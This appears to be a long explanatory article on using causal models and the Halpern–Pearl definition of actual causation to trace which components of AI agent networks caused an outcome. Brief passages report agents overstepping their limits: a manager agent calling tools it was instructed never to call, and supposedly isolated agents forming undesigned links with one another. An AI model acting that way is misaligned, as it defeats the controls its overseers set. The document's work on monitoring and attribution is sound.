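# Causal graphs of AI agent networks and how to tell which components drive an outcome

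## Agent networks, causal graphs and four questions about a result

An agent network is a set of language models, software tools and people that pass information or work to one another to produce a result. Each member is a component, such as a model with its role and instructions, a search tool, a shared memory, or a person who approves the work. When the result is bad or surprisingly good, people usually want to know which component was responsible. A causal graph helps make that question precise. It consists of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from A to B means that changing A can change B when the other variables in the graph are held fixed.

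Insurers already run such networks. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, which has used seven agents to handle small claims for spoiled food in Australia since July 2025. A planner starts the process, a cyber agent oversees data security, and four others verify the customer's cover, match the claim to a weather event, look for fraud and calculate the payout. An audit agent then summarises the decisions for a human, who decides on the payment. The process takes less than five minutes up to the human's review. According to Allianz's March 2026 update, *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, total processing time fell from around seven days to less than one. If a payout is wrong, the human has the audit agent's summary of what the other agents decided, but the mistake could have entered at any of those agents or in the summary itself.

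### Why results are hard to trace

Errors in a network often appear far from where they began. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how an invented fact, a misrouted message or a wrong tool call becomes the input of the next component, which may then process it without making any mistake of its own. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives a hypothetical example from software. An agent links a small change in a program's interface to an unrelated problem report, and the programmer approves the link without checking it. The next agent writes a flawed summary based on the wrong report, and a third uses that summary to pick reviewers with the wrong expertise. Anyone who starts from the badly chosen reviewers will look first at the agent that chose them. An investigator can look for the original error in the trace, the recorded sequence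 of messages, tool calls and actions in one run, but Qi and colleagues judge that reading traces by hand becomes impractical as they grow longer.

An engineer also can't count on seeing the same failure twice. Language models usually pick their words by sampling, and a small difference early in a run alters what every later step receives. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of 500 software problems, repeating each set-up ten times. The share of problems solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical repetitions. Setting the temperature (the parameter that controls sampling) to zero did not remove the spread, because the servers' arithmetic and their grouping of requests also vary. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on an average single try and 52.9%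 at least once in five tries, but only 15.5% on all five. A later paper, *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), still lists sampling and server-side grouping as threats to its conclusions.

To isolate the part of this variation that comes from the model, Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input. Over 1,140 runs of 19 tasks, the models mostly called the same tools in the same order, with a mean similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. They agreed less on the arguments they passed to those tools, at 0.69. When two runs diverged, 60% of the time they did so within the first two steps. Failure was correlated with differences in the choice and order of tools, but not with differences in arguments. The task set is small and the models are no longer the newest, so the exact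 figures deserve little weight. Because runs vary, a fault may disappear when someone repeats the run to look for it, and a repair may seem to work only because the second run was luckier.

People can also miss problems when they approve work they did not do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment in which one request, partway through a session, showed a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the requests with an automatic check. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people who are might do better, but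 they would have to do much better for their review to be dependable.

People signed unread files before agent networks existed. ProPublica reported, from internal records, that doctors at the American insurer Cigna denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022 without opening the patient's file, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna was later sued and defended its system, according to CBS News. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for scientific work, points out that a careful approval looks the same as a rubber stamp in a record that holds only "accepted" or "rejected". It also describes an experiment by Wang and Wang in which people could see only a coding agent's visible output. Their feedback never led to full success on a task, because many different internal faults can produce the same visible result.

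### The claims desk as a causal model

A small invented claims desk is enough to introduce the remaining vocabulary. Two search tools fetch the customer's current policy. A drafting agent writes the decision, a checking agent reviews it and a human clerk approves it. The desk has six variables, that is, six things that can take different values from one run to the next:

- T₁ and T₂, the results of the two search tools: each is *current*, *outdated* or *absent*.
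- D, the draft: 1 if it is wrong, 0 if it is right.
- M, the checking agent's lapse: 1 if it would miss an error on this claim, 0 if it would catch one.
- A, the clerk's decision: 1 for approval, 0 for refusal.
- W, the outcome: 1 if a wrong payment goes out, 0 if not.

Two equations then describe how the desk works:

- D = 1 if T₁ = *outdated* or T₂ = *outdated*, or if both tools are absent; otherwise D = 0.
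- W = D × M × A.

If either tool returns an outdated policy, the draft is wrong, whatever the other tool returns. If one tool is absent, the draft is right as long as the other returns the current policy. If both are absent, the drafting agent has nothing to work from and the draft counts as wrong. The product in the second equation equals 1 only when all three factors do, so a wrong payment happens only when the draft is wrong, the checker misses the error and the clerk approves.

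Variables together with such rules make up a structural causal model. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) gives the general form as V = f(parents of V, U), where the parents are the variable's direct causes in the model and U stands for everything else that affects it, including chance. A more realistic desk would have a U term in the equation for D, since a language model sometimes misreads even a current policy. T₁, T₂, M and A have no equations, and their values come from outside the model. For A, this is a substantial assumption, because it means the clerk's approval does not depend on what the draft contains. If the clerk reads the draft before deciding, A would need an equation that includes D.

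The graph has an arrow into each variable from every variable on the right-hand side of its equation. Arrows run from T₁ and T₂ to D, and from D, M and A to W. No arrow runs straight from either tool to W, because the tools affect the payment only through the draft. D is therefore a mediator, a variable through which one variable affects another. Whether a cause counts as direct depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller left out D, the arrows from the tools would go straight to W. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) makes this point in general terms. The graph also contains less information than the equations. The same five arrows would fit a desk where the draft goes wrong only if *both* tools return outdated policies, which an engineer would repair differently.

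### Observing a value and setting it

Suppose both tools read from the same document index. When the index is stale, both return outdated policies, and when it is fresh, both return current ones. The index is a common cause of T₁ and T₂, meaning that it influences both and makes them vary together, although neither tool affects the other. In the logs, every claim on which the first tool returned the current policy has a correct draft. Someone whose graph omits the index could wrongly take this as evidence that fixing the first tool alone would fix the drafts, when the second tool also returned the current policy on those claims.

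Feeding the current policy into the first tool's output while the index is stale would not fix the draft, because the second tool would still return the outdated policy. *Observing* that T₁ is current is good evidence that the index is fresh, but *setting* T₁ to current has no effect on the index. An intervention sets a variable from outside, regardless of what its usual causes would have produced. This one is written do(T₁ = *current*). *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) describes the operation as breaking the variable's dependence on its causal parents. In the model, the engineer replaces the variable's equation with the chosen value, keeps every other equation and works out the rest. On the graph, this removes the arrows into the variable and keeps the arrows out of it.

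A counterfactual applies the same operation to a run that has already happened. For example, in one run on a desk whose tools draw on separate sources, the first tool returned an outdated policy, the second returned a current one, the checker missed the error and the clerk approved. To find out what would have happened had the first tool returned the current policy, we keep T₂, M and A as they were in that run, set T₁ to *current* and recompute. Both D and W become 0. According to *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, questions about interventions typically concern future outcomes, while counterfactual questions concern events that have already occurred. Counterfactuals are harder to compute for an agent network than this example suggests, because nobody records all the randomness in a run.

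### Four questions

"Which component was responsible?" can be a request for at least four different things. Imagine a run in which both tools returned outdated policies, the checker missed the error, the clerk approved without reading and a wrong payment went out. The answers could be these:

- What caused this result? The outdated policies that the two tools returned.
- What contributes on average? The checking agent, if over a year it prevents more wrong payments than any other component.
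- What should be changed to repair it? The draft, because correcting one tool would have left the other's outdated policy in play.
- Who should answer for it? Perhaps a manager who gave the clerk more files than anyone could read, and who appears nowhere in the equations.

All of these can be true together. People who disagree about which component "really" caused the result have often asked different questions.

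Asking what caused this result is a question about a single event, which philosophers call token causation. Causal modelling often treats causes as values of variables, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation*, so a cause would be "T₁ was outdated" rather than "the first tool". The graph alone doesn't show which values caused the result. In an example from the same encyclopedia, Suzy throws a rock and breaks a window while Billy keeps hold of his. The graph has an arrow from Billy to the window because his throw would have broken it, but his not throwing didn't cause the breakage. Similarly, the claims desk graph keeps its arrow from T₂ to D even on days when the second tool returned the right policy. Some methods also give each cause a degree of responsibility. *AUDITA* (2026), a scheme for auditing networks of agents, does this for messages and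 for omissions, such as an order to halt that nobody sent. Its grades need not add up to one, so they can't be read as percentages of credit for the outcome.

Engineers usually measure a component's average contribution instead, which takes many runs to estimate. They can remove the component and measure the change in performance, or compute its Shapley value, which averages its effect over all the orders in which the team could be assembled. Either number may be a poor guide to the component's effect on the disputed payment. For example, a checker may have a high average contribution because it caught the previous ninety-nine wrong drafts, even though it missed this one.

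A repair must produce a correct outcome, so preventing the wrong one is not enough. If the clerk had refused, no wrong payment would have gone out, but the customer would still not have had a correct decision. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) counts an agent's action as a decisive error if correcting it turns the failed run into a success. It takes the earliest such action, the decisive step, as the root cause. Choosing the earliest is a convention, and the easiest lasting repair may be elsewhere, such as adding a date check on every policy before drafting begins, which the desk does not yet have.

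Who should answer for the payment depends on facts that the desk's equations leave out. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) treats an agent as responsible for an outcome if it had control over its action, the action caused the outcome, and it believed that it could have avoided responsibility by acting otherwise. Blame also depends on other factors, including how bad the outcome was and how much the agent would have had to sacrifice to avoid it. The paper sets aside a kind of responsibility that does not always require causation, such as a captain's responsibility for everything that happens on the ship. An Allianz executive appears to mean this kind in saying of Nemo that "ultimate responsibility always rests with a claims professional". That makes it clear who has the duty, and customers may well want it, but the answer is the same for every claim, so it doesn't help an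 engineer find which of the seven agents produced a wrong payout.

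## What the nodes and arrows stand for

An engineer looking for the source of a wrong payout usually already has two graphs. The wiring graph, often found in the design documents, has an arrow from A to B if A can send something to B. The message graph, which a monitoring tool can draw from the trace of one run, has an arrow from A to B if A did send something to B in that run. Neither is a causal graph, because neither shows whether changing A would change B. Software papers often call a message graph "causal" anyway, usually because it records which step triggered which.

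### Three graphs that look alike

Messages can depart from the wiring, as a small calculator built from three agents shows. In *Agentic AI Process Observability*, Fournier, Limonad and David (2025) of IBM Research set up a manager to hand out the work, a decomposer to break up expressions and a calculator agent to do the arithmetic with a set of tools. They instructed the manager to delegate and never to call the tools itself. In most of 290 runs on the same formula, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5, the manager called the tools directly. A wiring graph drawn from the instructions would have had no arrow from the manager to the tools. The instructions did not block the direct calls, so the researchers suggest a setting that gives the manager an empty list of tools.

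A component can receive a message and ignore it, so the message graph can have arrows that the causal graph lacks. Suppose a fraud-screening agent sends the claims desk's drafting agent a note on every claim, and the drafting agent writes the same draft whatever the note contains. The message graph has an arrow between them in every run, but the causal graph has none. The causal graph does need the arrow if the drafting agent disregarded today's note because it reported nothing unusual, but would have stopped work over a note reporting fraud, since changing the note can then change the draft.

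One agent can also influence another without sending a message. Two agents that never write to each other may use the same folder, where one overwrites a table of payout limits and the other reads it an hour later. Likewise, if the clerk approves every draft the checker does not object to, the checker's silence affects the decision, even though the trace contains no message between them.

The wiring graph can include channels that have no causal effect and omit ones that do. For example, it may show a channel from the checker to a clerk who approves everything regardless, and leave out the shared folder because the designer drew only the channels meant for messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out at OpenAI by staff of METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents the company had meant to isolate from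 one another had formed links that were not in the design. Roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated were unreliable in places, though only on a small scale.

Better recording helps with some of this. IBM's *Taming Uncertainty via Automation* (2025) recommends capturing model calls, tool use, database queries, human input, the context that agents pass on, the messages between them and the feedback loops that alter their behaviour. It also recommends keeping only a sample when there is too much data, so a missing arrow may just mean that the sample left out a message. *AgentSight* (2025) argues that existing tools capture either an agent's high-level intent or its actions on the computer, such as starting processes or changing files, but not both. The paper proposes monitoring the agent at the stable interfaces between it and the system.

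In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) also observe agents at system level, using fixed rules. They object to the usual practice of having a language model read the trace, because the model can give different answers on different readings, miss details and be misled by hostile text in a tool's output. A system-level record would probably include the overwritten table of payout limits and the later reading of it, but it would not show whether the agent that read the table used it.

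### Components, messages or steps

A node can stand for a component, a message or a single step, and one trace can supply all of these. *Mind the Gap* (2025) introduces AgentSeer, a tool that draws the trace of a run as two graphs, one of actions in time order and one of components such as agents, tools and memories. The choice of node determines what an intervention is. If the node is a checking agent, intervening means changing the agent for the whole run, for instance by giving it new instructions or a different model. Someone deciding whether to pay for a better checker needs this kind of graph, a graph of components. Investigating a single wrong payment requires a graph of steps, where a node might be the checker's third reply and intervening means replacing that reply while leaving the agent as it was.

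A graph of steps can also represent loops. Suppose the checker can send a draft back for correction. In a graph of components, arrows then run both ways between drafter and checker. Each depends on the other, so we can no longer compute each variable in turn from its direct causes, as the claims desk's equations did. The usual solution is to unroll the loop in time, with a separate node for each draft and each review. The first draft affects the first review, the first review affects the second draft, and so on, so the graph has no cycles.

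Chakraborty, Caulfield and Pym, in *Local Causal Reasoning in Multiagent Systems*, give a general recipe for this. Each component c has an "influence context", a list of the other components whose behaviour affects its next move, and a rule I_c that turns the current behaviour of c and of those others into its next behaviour. Exactly one component acts at each step. The unrolled model then has one variable for every component at every step:

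- If c acts at step i, then V_c(i) = I_c(V_c(i − 1), V_d(i − 1) for every d in the influence context of c).
- If c does not act at step i, then V_c(i) = V_c(i − 1).

Every arrow between components runs from step i − 1 to step i, so the graph can't contain a cycle. One of the paper's examples is a question-answering workflow with ten components. Its retriever, which fetches documents, reads from a memory cache that itself depends on the retriever. Over twenty steps, the ten components become 210 variables, counting the starting values, although most only copy the value from the previous step.

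The recipe treats the order in which the components act as an outside input. In many agent networks, however, a planning agent chooses which component acts next based on the work so far, so a different draft could change the schedule as well as the review. A model of such a network also needs an equation for the schedule.

### Memories, people and merged nodes

If the modeller draws a shared memory as a single node, the graph can show an influence that was impossible. Suppose one agent reads a customer's file at 10:00 and a second agent changes it at 10:05. A single node for the file creates a path from the second agent to the first, although the change came too late to affect what the first agent read. Drawing a separate node for each version of the file removes that path.

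It is also easy to leave out one of a memory's arrows. Chakraborty and colleagues describe the cache in their workflow as observed by the decoder, the component that writes the answer, but their formal list gives the decoder only one input, a port that delivers the assembled context. Perhaps they mean that the decoder observes the cache through that context. If the decoder could also read the cache directly, the missing arrow would matter, because their method relies on the port being the only path from the retrieval side to the answering side. The method lets an engineer change the retrieval side, leave the port unchanged, and conclude that all earlier findings about the answering side still hold.

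People need nodes in the graph too. *Beyond Black-Box Benchmarking* (2025) classifies interaction with a human as a kind of tool, alongside database searches and calls to other models. This works for a clerk when the desk asks for approval, since the request can be an arrow into the clerk's node and the decision an arrow out of it. It works less well for a supervisor who stops a run unasked, because the supervisor isn't responding to a call from any agent. The arrows into the clerk's node should also reflect what the clerk sees. If the clerk reads only an audit agent's summary, the draft can affect the approval only through that summary, so an arrow directly from the draft to the approval would be wrong.

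Modellers often merge nodes to make a large graph readable, but this can make a component look like a cause of something it doesn't affect. Suppose every draft has an amount and a covering letter. A style guide affects only the letter, and the payment depends only on the amount. If the modeller merges the letter and the amount into one "draft" node, the graph has arrows from the style guide to the draft and from the draft to the payment. The style guide then looks like a possible source of wrong payments.

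Merging nodes can also hide a cause. Suppose two reviewers work one after the other, and in every hundred drafts the first corrects five that were wrong while the second spoils five that were right. If they are merged into a single "review" node, that node has no effect on the number of wrong drafts. A manager might then keep or remove both reviewers, when it would be better to remove only the one who spoils drafts. So it is safer to start with separate nodes and merge them only after checking that they affect the same things in the same direction.

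### Two agents on the same base model

The claims desk's equations assume that whatever makes the draft wrong has no bearing on whether the checker would miss the error. This is plausible when a person checks a model's draft. But the drafting and checking agents may well run on the same base model, the underlying language model to which the designer adds a role and instructions. Whatever misleads one agent is then likely to mislead the other. A shared base model is a common cause of the wrong draft and the missed error, but it rarely appears in a wiring graph or a message graph.

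Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong. A checker that misses 20% of the wrong drafts lets an error through in 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of all cases. If the checker tends to miss the same errors that the drafter makes, and so misses 80% of the wrong drafts, it lets an error through in 0.10 × 0.80 = 8% of all cases.

The same checker can have both miss rates, depending on how someone measures them. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 claims contain a clause that the base model tends to misread. The drafter gets 80 of those 200 wrong, and the checker misreads the same clause and misses all 80 errors. On the other 800 claims, the drafter makes 20 errors and the checker catches every one. In total, 100 drafts are wrong, and the 80 that the checker misses become wrong payments if the clerk approves them.

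An engineer tests the checker by planting errors in drafts for randomly chosen claims. One claim in five has the difficult clause, so the checker misses 20% of the planted errors. From this, the engineer expects wrong payments in 2% of cases, but the true figure is 8%. The estimate is too low because an error that occurs naturally is evidence that the claim has the difficult clause, while a planted error is not, for the same reason that correcting one search tool's output didn't update the stale index.

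Another checker on the same base model would miss the same 80 errors. A checker that missed 20% of every kind of error, regardless of the clause, would miss only 16 of them.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a standard test question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. In its largest dataset, which covered 349 models with about 12,000 answers each, the rate of agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for two models from the same developer and about 8 points higher for two with the same architecture. One pair of Llama models, an image-reading model and a related text model, agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more similar errors, so upgrading the drafter and the checker together might leave fewer errors in the drafts but a larger share of them undetected.

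Getting the checker from a different company may not make its errors independent of the drafter's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found a mean correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.78 after removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising outcome makes everyone wrong in the same direction. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research with other forecasters, so the comparison is rough. GPT-4o is also an old model now. Neither paper tested a drafter and a checker working together, but together they give good reason not to assume that two models' errors are independent.

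### What records can and cannot establish

A passive record is made without interfering in the run. If its timestamps are right, it shows the order of events, which rules out any arrow from a later event to an earlier one. Records of many runs also show which events tend to occur together, but several causal graphs can usually fit the same records.

Suppose the desk's logs show that the checker missed 80 of the last 100 wrong drafts. Either a shared blind spot or an arrow from the draft to the checker's lapse could explain this. Perhaps the drafter's wrong drafts are worded very confidently, which leads the checker to pass them whatever kind of claim they contain. Collecting another thousand wrong drafts would measure the 80% more precisely but wouldn't favour either explanation. Knowing which claims contained the difficult clause would help, but people seldom log that before they have discovered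 the blind spot.

The engineer can test the two explanations with an intervention, planting wrong drafts on randomly chosen claims in the drafter's usual confident wording. The checker should miss about 20% of them if the shared blind spot is to blame, and about 80% if the wording is. A checker on a different base model might fix a shared blind spot, while rewriting the draft in neutral language before the checker reads it may be enough to fix the wording problem.

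Records sometimes contain the equivalent of an intervention. If the desk assigns each claim to one of two checkers at random, nothing about the claim influences which checker receives it, so a difference between their miss rates larger than chance would produce comes from the checkers. Without such an equivalent, inferring arrows from a record requires assumptions, usually that the record covers every channel, that its entries are accurate and that no hidden common cause affects two of the variables. Each assumption may be reasonable for a particular network, but it can't be confirmed from the record alone.

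Records can also fail to show who authorised an action, which matters when someone has to answer for it. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, consider an agent that uses the same tools for two assignments at once. They prove that if no logged field identifies the assignment, the same log fits more than one way of dividing the actions between the two.

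The paper's worked example fails because its two ways of dividing six actions, by trace and by tool, put the same three actions under the first assignment. The proof doesn't depend on the example. Moving one of those three actions to the other assignment would leave every logged field unchanged. The paper proposes attaching the assignment's identity to each action as it happens, through a gateway between the agent and its tools. It also keeps the graph of who authorised what separate from the graph of which action triggered which, since one assignment can cover unrelated actions.

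### Two ways of building a graph from records

Software draws the Dynamic Interaction Graph (DIG) while a network is still running. Yang, Lee and colleagues designed it in *DIG to Heal* (2026) for agents that have no fixed roles or workflow and decide among themselves who does what, so there is no useful wiring graph. The graph has two kinds of node. An activation node stands for one period of work by one agent, and an event node stands for something an agent produced, such as a subtask or a partial result. Arrows run from an activation to each event it produced, and from an event to each activation it triggered. An agent that works five times has five activation nodes, so loops are already unrolled.

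During each activation, the agent labels every waiting event. It can consume the event, leave it for later, send it to another agent or discard it. Software then looks for bad patterns in the shape of the graph, such as a final answer submitted while some unfinished subtask has no path leading to it, or two agents solving the same subtask. When it finds one, it adds a warning to the next message, redirects the message or sends a new one.

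Yang and colleagues tested DIG on artificial tasks in which agents had to split up work, process the parts and merge the results. They compared teams with and without DIG in ten settings, with ten runs of each. The average error in the final result was lower with DIG in nine settings, but they found the improvement statistically significant in only three. The number of failures detected usually went up with DIG. They think this is because teams kept working and met new problems when they would otherwise have submitted an incomplete answer. The results give modest support for using the warnings to improve teamwork, but they don't test whether the arrows are causal.

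DIG makes the strong assumption that its arrows form a complete trace "on which all causal influence propagates", as Yang and colleagues describe it. This excludes any influence through the shared folder or the shared base model. The agents also label the messages themselves. An agent may mark a message as consumed without using its content, or discard a message after reading something in it that changes its later work.

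DIG's diagnosis also doesn't use the content of messages. Two runs count as equivalent if their nodes, arrows and labels match. A claims desk that passed an outdated policy from search to draft to approval would have the same graph as one that passed a current policy along the same route. DIG can therefore find lost, repeated or stalled work, but not a wrong fact passed along the proper route. Yang and colleagues prove that every diagnosis based only on observable interactions can be computed from the graph, but they define such a diagnosis as one that gives the same verdict for any two runs with equivalent graphs, so the theorem adds little to the definition.

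The IBM method of Fournier and colleagues starts from many runs of the same task. Software logs each tool call with its time and the agent that made it, and treats each pairing of an agent with a tool as one kind of activity. The method builds two graphs from this log. The process view shows which activities follow which and how often. The causal view shows which activities depend on which, as inferred from their timing, and marks the points where runs split into different paths. A language model then compares a split with the written instructions to assess whether the developer asked for it or it arose by accident.

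This is how the researchers found that the manager was doing the calculator agent's work. They also found that the calculator agent used a tool for parentheses on a formula that originally had none, because the model had added some.

Fournier and colleagues also work out how many runs such a graph needs. Estimating the share p of runs that take a given path, to within a margin E, requires n = Z²p(1 − p)/E² runs, where Z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For a path that half the runs take and a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 385, so their 290 runs would give a margin of nearly 6 points. If only 1% of runs take a path, an engineer needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The formulas assume that the runs are independent and that the network stays the same throughout, so a new version of the model would require a new set of runs.

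More runs make the frequencies more reliable, but they don't change what can be inferred from times in the causal view. The calculator agent was instructed to multiply first, then divide, then add and finally subtract. If it follows this order, the division always comes before the addition, and a method based on times could draw an arrow from the division to the addition. The arrow would be correct in the sense that delaying the division would delay the addition. But if the division returned the wrong number, the addition would still be 1 + 2 = 3.

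## Being a cause of one particular result

To find out what caused a wrong payment, an investigator can take each event in the run and ask whether the payment would still have gone out without it. An event is a but-for cause of a result if the result would not have occurred without it. In the claims desk's model, T₁ = *outdated* is a but-for cause of W = 1 if both happened in this run and some other value of T₁ would have made W = 0. Courts use the same test, and it gives sensible answers as long as nothing else would have produced the same result.

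### Where the but-for test fails

In the run where only the first tool returned an outdated policy, correcting that tool's output would have prevented the wrong payment. So would a correct draft, a checker that caught the error, or a refusal by the clerk. The run therefore has four but-for causes, and the test doesn't show which one was at fault, even when it identifies causes correctly.

The answer can also depend on what the investigator substitutes for the event. Suppose the first tool returned an outdated policy and the second returned nothing. If the first tool had returned the current policy, the draft would have been right. Switching the tool off would not have fixed the draft, because the drafting agent would have had nothing to work from. The outdated policy still counts as a but-for cause, since one alternative that prevents the payment is enough, but an engineer who tests components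 only by switching them off would miss it.

When both tools return outdated policies, the draft would still be wrong if only one were corrected. Neither is a but-for cause, although the draft was wrong only because of them. This is called overdetermination, where two causes are present and either would have been enough alone.

If both tools read the same stale index and the graph includes it, the test identifies the index as a cause, because a fresh index would have given both tools the current policy. The investigator has to let that change affect both tools at once. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses a graph with this structure to argue against an earlier definition that examined one causal path at a time. Refreshing the index appears to make no difference through the first tool if the second tool's output is held at *outdated*, and the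 same happens when the tools' roles are swapped.

The other difficult case is preemption, in which one cause produces the result but a backup would have produced it otherwise. Suppose a payment agent sends a wrong payment at 10:00, and a backup agent sends any approved payment that has not gone out by 10:05. If the first agent had not acted, the backup would have sent the same wrong payment, so the first agent's action is not a but-for cause. Philosophers usually illustrate preemption with Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Most people would still say that Suzy broke the bottle and that the first agent sent the payment.

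### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, two computer scientists, proposed a definition in 2001 that runs the but-for test with parts of the situation held in place. They revised it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. In the 2015 version, X stands for one or more variables, x for the values they had in this run, and φ for the result. X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

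- **AC1.** X = x and φ both happened.
- **AC2.** There is a set H of other variables, and a different setting x′ for X, such that changing X to x′ while keeping H at its actual values h makes φ false. In symbols: [X ← x′, H ← h] ¬φ.
- **AC3.** X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

The set H can be empty, in which case AC2 is the ordinary but-for test. Every single-event but-for cause is therefore an actual cause. AC3 excludes irrelevant additions, such as the sneeze in "the clerk approved the payment and sneezed".

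The backup payment needs four variables. P = 1 if the first agent sends the payment, R = 1 if the backup agent is running, S = 1 if the backup sends the payment, and W = 1 if a wrong payment goes out. The equations are:

- S = 1 if R = 1 and P = 0; otherwise S = 0.
- W = 1 if P = 1 or S = 1; otherwise W = 0.

In this run P = 1, R = 1, S = 0 and W = 1. Setting P to 0 makes S = 1, so W stays at 1. But the backup sent nothing in this run, so under AC2 the investigator can hold S at 0. Setting P to 0 then gives W = 0, which makes the first agent's payment an actual cause. The backup's presence is not an actual cause, because the first agent still sends the wrong payment when R is set to 0, and W stays at 1 whatever the investigator holds in place.

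If only T₁ changes to *current*, the second tool's actual value still makes the draft wrong, and holding more variables at their actual values can't prevent the payment. Changing both tools to *current* prevents it, and neither change is enough alone, so the actual cause is the pair of outdated policies, and each policy is only part of that cause. Halpern remarks that such parts often correspond to what people call causes in everyday language.

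The earlier versions have a more permissive AC2, which lets the variables in H take values they did not have. An investigator may suppose that the second tool returned the current policy, in which case the first tool's outdated policy makes the difference. The same holds with the tools swapped, so each is a cause on its own. Because this freedom could make almost anything a cause, the 2001 version also requires that the result still occur when X has its actual value and H has its supposed values, whichever of the remaining variables are set back to their actual values. The 2005 version requires this to hold even when only some of the variables in H take their supposed values.

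Halpern's example of two companies polluting a river shows where the versions disagree, and its numbers also work for two agents overloading a service. The first agent sends 100 requests and the second sends 60. If the service fails at 120 requests, both are but-for causes. If it fails at 50, the case is like the two tools. If it fails at 80, the first agent's requests alone would bring it down but the second's would not, so only the first agent is a cause under the 2015 version. Under the earlier versions the second is a cause too, provided that the first could have sent, say, 50 requests, because the service would then have failed only with the second's 60 added. Halpern says the law would typically count the smaller polluter as contributing, but he leaves open which answer is right.

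Richard Wright's NESS test, an alternative from legal theory, counts an event as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. The first tool's outdated policy, the checker's lapse and the clerk's approval were together sufficient for the wrong payment, and without the outdated policy, the other two would not have been. The same reasoning applies to each tool, so each is a cause under this test as well. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which a version of the NESS test agrees with the Halpern–Pearl definition of that time.

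The verdict also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Suppose the trace shows that the drafting agent copied its figures from the first tool, and would have turned to the second only if the first had not supplied an outdated policy. Adding a variable for each act of copying turns overdetermination into preemption. The first tool's policy becomes an actual cause, and the second's is not even part of one, like Billy's rock. Supplying this detail may be the most useful thing a trace can do, but the modeller needs evidence that the agent really copied the figures, because a language model can cite one document after relying on another.

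### Degree of responsibility

Some actual causes matter more to a result than others. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define the degree of responsibility of X = x for a result φ as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables whose values must change before φ depends on X. The degree is 0 if X = x is not a cause. They use the 2001 definition of cause, which allows those changes.

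Their main example is a vote. If a candidate wins 6–5, every supporter has responsibility 1, because one changed vote would have reversed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others must change sides before any one vote decides the outcome, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. The same numbers apply to eleven agents that choose an answer by majority vote.

On the claims desk, both tools' policies are outdated, the checker misses the error and the clerk approves. If the checker had caught the error, the outcome would have changed without any other change, so the checker's lapse has a k of 0 and a responsibility of 1. Changing the first tool's policy would change the outcome only if the second tool's policy had already been changed to *current*, so the first tool's policy has a k of 1 and a responsibility of 1/2.

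| Event in the run | But-for cause? | Actual cause (2015 version)? | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tool returns an outdated policy | No | Part of a joint cause | 1/2 |
| Second tool returns an outdated policy | No | Part of a joint cause | 1/2 |
| Draft is wrong | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Checker misses the error | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Clerk approves | Yes | Yes | 1 |

Many people would object to this ranking because the tools score lower than the checker and the clerk, even though the tools introduced the error and the other two only failed to stop it. The ranking makes sense as a measure of fault tolerance, a use that Chockler and Halpern suggest. A component with responsibility 1 settled the outcome on its own, and a designer who wants a robust network should avoid having such components. The desk had no further safeguard to make up for a failure by the checker or the clerk.

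The scores are less convincing as an account of who did what in a particular run. Since W = D × M × A, the checker's lapse and the clerk's approval have responsibility 1 for every wrong payment, whatever went wrong earlier. Their scores follow from the desk's design, so we learn nothing from them about this claim. Adding tools also lowers each tool's score. With five tools reading one stale index, each outdated policy would have responsibility 1/5, although the desk would be no safer. The index would have responsibility 1 if it were in the graph.

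Scores can also change with the level of detail in the graph. In Chockler and Halpern's analysis, Suzy has responsibility 1/2 in a graph that records only who threw. In a graph that also records whose rock hit the bottle, she has responsibility 1, because Billy's rock did not hit and holding that fact fixed requires no change. Her responsibility returns to 1/2 if the modeller rules out as unreasonable a scenario in which Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's perfectly accurate throw misses. The payment agent's score would likewise depend on whether the investigator may suppose that a working backup stayed idle.

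### Norms and defaults

A common reply is that causal structure alone can't pick out the cause people care about. No manager froze this payment, so if the desk's model included a variable for every manager with the power to freeze payments, each one's inaction would be a but-for cause with responsibility 1. Nobody would list them all in an incident report, because nobody expected them to act.

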